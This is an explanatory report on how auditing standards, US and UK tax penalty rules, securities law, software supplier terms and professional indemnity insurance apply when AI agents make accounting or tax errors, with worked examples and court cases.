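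Advisers also have to tell clients promptly when they discover an error in an earlier return. With human preparers, this usually involves one client at a time. If a firm finds that its agent has misapplied a deduction all season, it may have to review hundreds of returns and contact every affected client. A firm can do this quickly only if it has recorded which version of the agent worked on which return.

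Unlicensed preparers are mostly outside these rules. In 2014, a federal appeals court ruled that the IRS couldn't use its authority over those who represent taxpayers to regulate people who only prepare returns. But when a return claims certain benefits, including the child tax credit, separate diligence rules require every paid preparer to ask about information that seems wrong and record the answers.

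### Do agents need their own rules?

Most of the bodies that set or enforce auditing standards are relying on existing principles. The FRC holds people and firms accountable regardless of the technology, and the IAASB's guides add no requirements. The SEC has published a statement by its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Another SEC official had argued in June that the technology was changing too quickly for prescriptive guidance. Most of the audit firms that spoke to the PCAOB's staff in 2024 didn't see existing standards as an obstacle to using AI.

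The best argument for this position is that the auditor's duty doesn't depend on the tool, because an audit opinion needs enough evidence whether a trainee or an agent collects it. Detailed rules could also become outdated. Requiring a person to reread every document might be sensible with a weak model but wasteful with a strong one, and it would rule out procedures like the agent that reads all 1,000 contracts. Hood (2026) reports in *PCAOB's Logothetis* that the PCAOB's current chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job.

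Calls for more specific standards come largely from people who want auditors to use AI more. In remarks published as the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a member of its board, speaking personally, warned that unclear standards could push firms back to less effective manual methods that they know inspectors will accept. The member asked for guidance on validating models, documenting their use and controlling quality. Other proposals were to develop standards in stages, with testing before adoption, and to train inspectors to evaluate AI procedures fairly. Gadzhieva reports for CalCPA that major audit firms have also asked for clear guidance, because the PCAOB has never formally confirmed their view that existing standards allow AI. The Center for Audit Quality's *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (2026) asked only that research on data and technology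 continue.

These are mostly requests for certainty, not for stricter limits on agents. But general principles also leave a safety gap, because they settle who is responsible for an error but not how much testing is enough. One firm might certify a tool after it handles 20 test contracts without a mistake, while another might require 2,000, and both could call this professional judgement. At 95% confidence, the tool's error rate could be as high as 14% after passing the first test, but only 0.15% after passing the second.

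A narrow rule could deal with this without becoming outdated. It would require firms to measure how often a tool misses what it is meant to find, separately for each use, and to record the result with the model version. Firms would repeat the test whenever the model changed. The FRC already suggests much of this, but its guidance isn't binding.

The main objection is the cost of proving compliance. The CalCPA article cites a PCAOB board member's warning that inspectors might demand so much documentation of AI models that AI procedures would cost more to defend than manual sampling. Firms might then go back to testing 60 contracts out of 1,000, even where an agent would find more errors. A rule that required firms to document only error rates and model versions would reduce that risk. In the meantime, US firms will learn how much testing is enough mainly from the deficiencies inspectors report.

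## Who is liable when an agent gets the numbers wrong?

Professional standards also matter after an error has done harm, because courts use them to judge whether an accountant took reasonable care. Using an agent hardly changes who has to answer to the tax authority or investors, but it may change who ends up paying, because contracts and insurance policies can pass the cost to somebody else.

An agent can't be liable because it isn't a legal person, so nobody can sue it. In 2024, Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot on its website was responsible for its own wrong answer about a bereavement fare. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but a company that signs a tax return or a set of accounts would probably lose with the same argument.

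### An overstated deduction

Suppose a self-employed architect in the US orders $40,000 of equipment, then cancels the order and gets a refund. An agent preparing the architect's tax return finds the invoice, misses the refund and deducts the $40,000. At a combined tax rate of 30%, the architect pays $12,000 less than the $60,000 owed.

When the IRS finds the error, the architect owes the $12,000 and interest. The IRS may also impose an accuracy-related penalty, which *Internal Revenue Code § 6662* sets at 20% of the underpayment, or $2,400 here. It can do so for negligence, which includes any failure to make a reasonable attempt to comply with tax law, or for a substantial understatement of tax. An individual's understatement is substantial if it exceeds both $5,000 and 10% of the correct tax (5% for people who claim the deduction for business income). The architect's $12,000 is over all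 these limits. The IRS can also penalize a smaller error if it resulted from negligence, which has no minimum amount.

The architect can avoid the penalty under section 6664 by showing reasonable cause and good faith, but would still owe the tax and interest. *Return Related Penalties* (2026), part of the IRS staff manual, explains that the most important factor is usually how hard the taxpayer tried to report the right amount. A taxpayer may be excused for an isolated slip in copying a figure, or for relying on a professional adviser if they gave the adviser all the necessary information and had no reason to doubt the adviser's competence.

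An agent probably doesn't count as such an adviser. The manual defines advice as an analysis or conclusion by "a person other than the taxpayer", and the Tax Court has held that software isn't professional advice, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *Dealers Auto Auction of Southwest LLC v. Commissioner*. Relying on a human adviser can still protect a taxpayer from penalties. The tax law blog Federal Tax Procedure (2026) discusses a case in which the court excused a couple from disputed penalties because they had relied on a large advisory firm for their research tax credits.

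If the architect hires an accountant who uses an agent, the outcome is less certain. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) leaves this question for a future case. The architect would still be relying on the accountant's judgement, so the defence should normally work. It would be much weaker if the architect knew the accountant filed the agent's output without checking it.

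The UK has a similar rule. A careless error can bring a penalty of up to 30% of the lost tax, but a taxpayer who took reasonable care pays none. To avoid a penalty for an adviser's mistake, the taxpayer must have taken reasonable care to prevent it.

### "The software did it"

US taxpayers have been blaming software for decades, usually without success. Courts often quote a line from *Bunney* (2000) that tax software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it". TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects Geithner Defense* (2010) covers a 2010 case in which a taxpayer pointed out that Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner had also made mistakes with TurboTax. The court upheld the penalty because the fault lay in how the taxpayer had used the program.

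In the U.S. Tax Court case *Morales v. Commissioner* (2012), two people had each claimed an $8,000 credit for first-time home buyers, although they had sold a home less than three years earlier. They blamed TurboTax but did not give the court the program's instructions or a record of what they had entered, and no other evidence showed a programming flaw. Each had to pay a $1,600 penalty.

The court did excuse a taxpayer named Olsen, who made a data entry error in his tax software. According to the law firm Wood LLP, he had to report interest from a trust on a form he had never dealt with before, and he had bought a more sophisticated version of the software to get it right. The court upheld the penalty against the Busch couple, who blamed a feature of their software for an entry error that overstated their mortgage interest by about $2 million. Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen*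 notes that even a quick glance at the return would probably have caught the error.

The most useful case for companies that use agents is *Dealers Auto Auction* (2025). The company had to report every cash payment above $10,000 to the IRS, and had bought software for this after failing to report them all in 2014. For 2016 it filed 116 forms and missed at least 266 more, which led to penalties of $118,140. The company blamed a software malfunction. According to Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information-reporting failures*, the court accepted that a malfunction could be an excuse but found no proof that one had happened. The company also couldn't show that its staff had entered the data correctly, and it should have noticed a problem when the number of forms fell from 212 in 2014 to 116.

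These cases involve penalties with slightly different rules, but they suggest what someone who relied on an agent would have to prove. With ordinary software, a taxpayer can enter the same figures again and show the court the wrong result. An agent may give the right answer the second time, so the taxpayer needs the log from the first run, the documents the agent read and the model version. The *Bunney* line also fits agents less well. The architect gave the agent a genuine invoice and a genuine record of the refund, and the agent failed to connect them. A court would therefore probably look less at what the architect entered and more at whether the architect reviewed the return, because someone who remembers cancelling a $40,000 order should notice a deduction for it.

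### Tax cases about AI

US courts do not yet seem to have ruled on a penalty for a tax return prepared by AI. The cases so far are about invented legal authorities. In *Clinco* (2026), a lawyer cited four cases to the Tax Court, and a language model appeared to have invented three of them. Parker Tax Publishing's *Tax Court Chides Attorney for Apparent AI-Generated Case Cites* (2026) reports that the court rejected the argument the citations supported but imposed no sanctions. The court is now considering rules on the misuse of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers* (2026) quotes Judge Mark Holmes as saying that it wants to "proceed gingerly", because more than three-quarters of its cases involve people without a lawyer, who aren't bound by lawyers' ethics rules.

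In a similar, earlier UK case, *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a taxpayer appealed against a penalty for not reporting a capital gain and gave the tribunal nine past decisions that seemed to help. The tribunal found that an AI system had invented all nine. It accepted that the taxpayer hadn't known this, and upheld the penalty.

RealClearMarkets' *Why Taxpayers Shouldn't Rely Exclusively On AI* (2026) reports that the IRS has warned taxpayers not to rely on AI for complex tax questions. Such warnings could make it harder to argue that unchecked reliance was reasonable, but a court still looks at each taxpayer's experience and effort. A retired person who asked three chatbots and checked the IRS website has a better case than a finance director who did neither.

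### What a tax preparer owes

If a paid accountant prepared the architect's return, the architect is still accountable to the IRS for every figure, but the accountant may face a separate penalty. Under *26 U.S.C. § 6694*, a preparer who knew, or reasonably should have known, of a position without substantial legal support pays the greater of $1,000 or half the fee for the return. With a fee of $1,500, the penalty would be $1,000. For wilful or reckless conduct, it rises to the greater of $5,000 or 75% of the fee.

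No legal authority supports a deduction for equipment that the architect never bought, so the dispute would be about what the accountant should have known. If the client supplied bank statements showing the refund, the IRS has a good argument. The accountant can plead reasonable cause. Under the regulations, that defense depends partly on how often the preparer makes such errors and whether the firm has normal procedures for catching them. An isolated error is easier to excuse than the same error on 100 returns, and an agent is more likely than a person to repeat an error that way.

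The architect could also sue the accountant for negligence, and would have to prove that the accountant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss. That loss would normally include the $2,400 penalty and the cost of correcting the return, but not the $12,000, which the architect owed anyway. US courts disagree about whether the architect can recover interest, since the architect had the use of the money in the meantime.

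A missed deduction is different because the client pays more tax than they owe. RealClearMarkets points out that this can go unnoticed. A US taxpayer can usually claim a refund within three years of filing, but the IRS has much less reason to look for an overpayment than for an underpayment.

### Revenue in the wrong year

Suppose a listed US company signs a $6 million contract on 1 January to provide three years of technical support. Its agent records all $6 million as revenue in the first year. The correct figure is $2 million, so the company reports a pre-tax profit of $20 million when it earned $16 million.

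Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material misstatement and the accounts fairly present the company's position. An executive who didn't know about the agent's error hasn't certified this falsely. But the executives also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls and have evaluated them. If nobody had ever tested the agent, that statement could be false even if they didn't know about the error.

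Section 906 adds criminal penalties, but only for executives who certify a report knowing that it doesn't meet the requirements. The maximum is a $1 million fine and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if they did so wilfully. Executives don't face these penalties for an agent's mistake they don't know about, but they might if they sign after the controller has warned them about the contract.

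The company then has to restate (correct and reissue) its accounts. Once it decides that investors should no longer rely on the old version, it has four business days to announce this. Since 2023, stock exchange rules have also required it to recover executives' bonuses that depended on the wrong figures, whoever was at fault. If the chief financial officer received 1% of pre-tax profit, for example, the company must recover $40,000.

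Investors' claims depend heavily on how they bought their shares:

| Who is liable | To whom | What has to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Company | The SEC | Inaccurate books, without any need to prove intent |
| Company | Investors who bought on the stock market | A material misstatement, made intentionally or recklessly, that caused their loss |
| Company | Investors who bought in a public offering | A material misstatement in the offering document, without any need to prove fault |
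| Executives | Prosecutors | They knew the report was non-compliant when they certified it |
| Auditor | The company | Lack of reasonable care, and a loss that resulted from it |
| Auditor | Investors who bought in a public offering | A material misstatement in the audited accounts, unless the auditor proves a reasonable investigation |

To win a claim, investors who bought on the stock market would need evidence about the people involved, not just proof that the agent made a mistake. Messages showing that managers knew the agent often recorded contracts in the wrong year but left it running would be one example. Similarly, under UK law, a listed company has to compensate investors for a misleading statement in its annual report only if a director or similar manager knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it.

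### When the auditor misses the error

An auditor isn't negligent just because the audit missed a misstatement, since an audit offers only reasonable assurance. The company has to show that a competent auditor would have done something differently. Professional standards are the usual measure of competence, and they also apply if the auditor's own agent misunderstood the contract.

Agents may make negligence easier to prove. If an agent flags a clause in a support contract and the auditor dismisses the flag without explanation, the claimant's lawyers can find both facts in the file, whereas a trainee who overlooks the clause leaves no record of it. Firms that respond by keeping fewer records may breach auditing standards, which require documentation, and would struggle to show that they had been careful.

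The auditor can also blame the client, whose agent made the mistake. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), the auditor had wrongly advised the society that it could use a particular accounting method. The UK Supreme Court held the auditor liable for the resulting loss, but the damages were reduced by half because the society's own business decisions had contributed to the loss.

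Outsiders have a harder time recovering losses from an auditor. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the UK's highest court decided that auditors owe a duty to the company and its shareholders as a body, and normally not to individuals who use the accounts to decide whether to buy shares. In the US, the rules vary by state. New York requires something close to a direct relationship between the auditor and the person who relied on the accounts. Many other states also allow claims by a limited group that the auditor knew would rely on the accounts, such as a bank that asked for audited accounts before making a loan.

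### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

The best-known case of an accounting firm paying for AI errors involved a consulting report, not an audit. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The department published Deloitte's report in July 2025. Newsday (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, found it contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment and references to academic papers that don't exist.

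Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department said the substance of the review still stood. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) didn't blame the software and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

The refund was a settlement between the two parties, so it doesn't show what a court would have awarded. It also compensated the department for poor work, not for a loss caused by the errors. A firm whose agent produced a material error in a client's accounts could face a much larger claim, because lenders and investors might have acted on the figures. Such an error might also take longer to find than a made-up citation, which anyone can look up, because readers of published accounts can't see the contract behind a revenue figure.

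### What software suppliers promise

An accountant who has compensated a client for an agent's error may want to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent, but the contract usually makes this difficult. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Standards on AI and Tax Preparation Would Protect Businesses* (2026), an opinion piece, accuses accounting software companies of promoting AI tools while passing liability for errors to their customers.

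OpenAI's terms for individual users outside Europe that took effect in December 2024 are typical. Users were not to rely on the output as their only source of facts or in place of professional advice, and OpenAI capped its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but caps linked to fees are common in business software too. If the company with the support contract paid $30,000 a year for its agent and had such a cap, it could recover at most $30,000, even if its restatement cost millions. A UK auditor could be in a particularly awkward position, because by law auditors can limit their own liability for negligence only if the client's shareholders agree.

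Courts don't enforce every cap on liability. In the UK, a limit in a supplier's standard terms has to be reasonable, and many US states won't enforce one in cases of fraud or gross negligence. The EU's new product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product, but they cover only injury, damaged property and lost personal data, not a purely financial loss such as a tax penalty.

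Some tax software comes with an accuracy guarantee. TurboTax has long promised to pay any penalty and interest that result from an error in its calculations. The guarantee covers work that a tax engine already does reliably. It wouldn't help the architect, because the program would have calculated the tax correctly, but with a deduction that shouldn't have been there. A guarantee that an agent will find the refund and leave out the deduction would be worth much more, but would also be much more expensive for the supplier to honour.

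### What insurers ask and exclude

Accountants buy professional indemnity insurance, which pays claims from clients who lost money through the accountant's negligence. *When AI tools go wrong*, from the Australian insurance broker Accountancy Insurance, argues that, with or without AI, the policy applies if the accountant breached a professional duty and somebody else suffered a financial loss.

Insurance cover for an agent's errors can depend on the wording of the policy. Fenwick, a US law firm, reports that a growing number of insurers are narrowing their cover for AI at 2026 renewals. Some exclude liability for AI outputs or for the use of other companies' AI tools. Others charge more or refuse cover. These changes often appear in definitions or application forms, so a firm that looks only for a clause labelled "AI exclusion" may miss them.

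Broad insurance exclusions apply to any claim "arising out of" AI. Courts tend to read those words widely, according to Agent Liability EU, an anonymous website. If an accountant carelessly approves an agent's mistake, the client has an ordinary negligence claim, but the accountant's insurer could refuse to pay because the agent made the original mistake.

Insurers also want to know more about a firm's use of AI before they offer cover. MinterEllisonRuddWatts' *AI risks* suggests that when a firm says it uses AI, an insurer should ask exactly what the AI does, what could go wrong and how that could make the firm liable. If the firm says that a person reviews every return when nobody does, the insurer may later be able to reduce or refuse a claim.

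A firm may also lose its cover before a claim arrives. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* notes that claims often arrive long after the mistake. Most professional indemnity policies cover claims made while the policy is in force, whenever the work took place. If an agent's error in a 2026 return leads to a claim in 2029, the firm needs cover in 2029, and by then its policy may exclude AI.

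If an AI tool makes the same mistake for many clients, the insurer may treat the losses as one claim or as many, an issue Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan discuss in connection with a report from the Lloyd's insurance market. Suppose a tax firm pays the first $10,000 of each claim, and the insurer pays up to $1 million per claim beyond that.

| The agent's repeated mistake | Firm pays if it is one claim | Firm pays if there are separate claims |
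|---|---|---|
| 100 clients lose $3,000 each | $10,000 | $300,000 |
| 20 clients lose $100,000 each | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |

A firm is better off if many small losses count as one claim, because each loss alone would fall below the deductible. It is better off if a few large losses count as separate claims, provided the policy has no overall annual limit. Few firms can predict which pattern of losses their agent's mistakes will cause, so they need to know how the policy would treat both.
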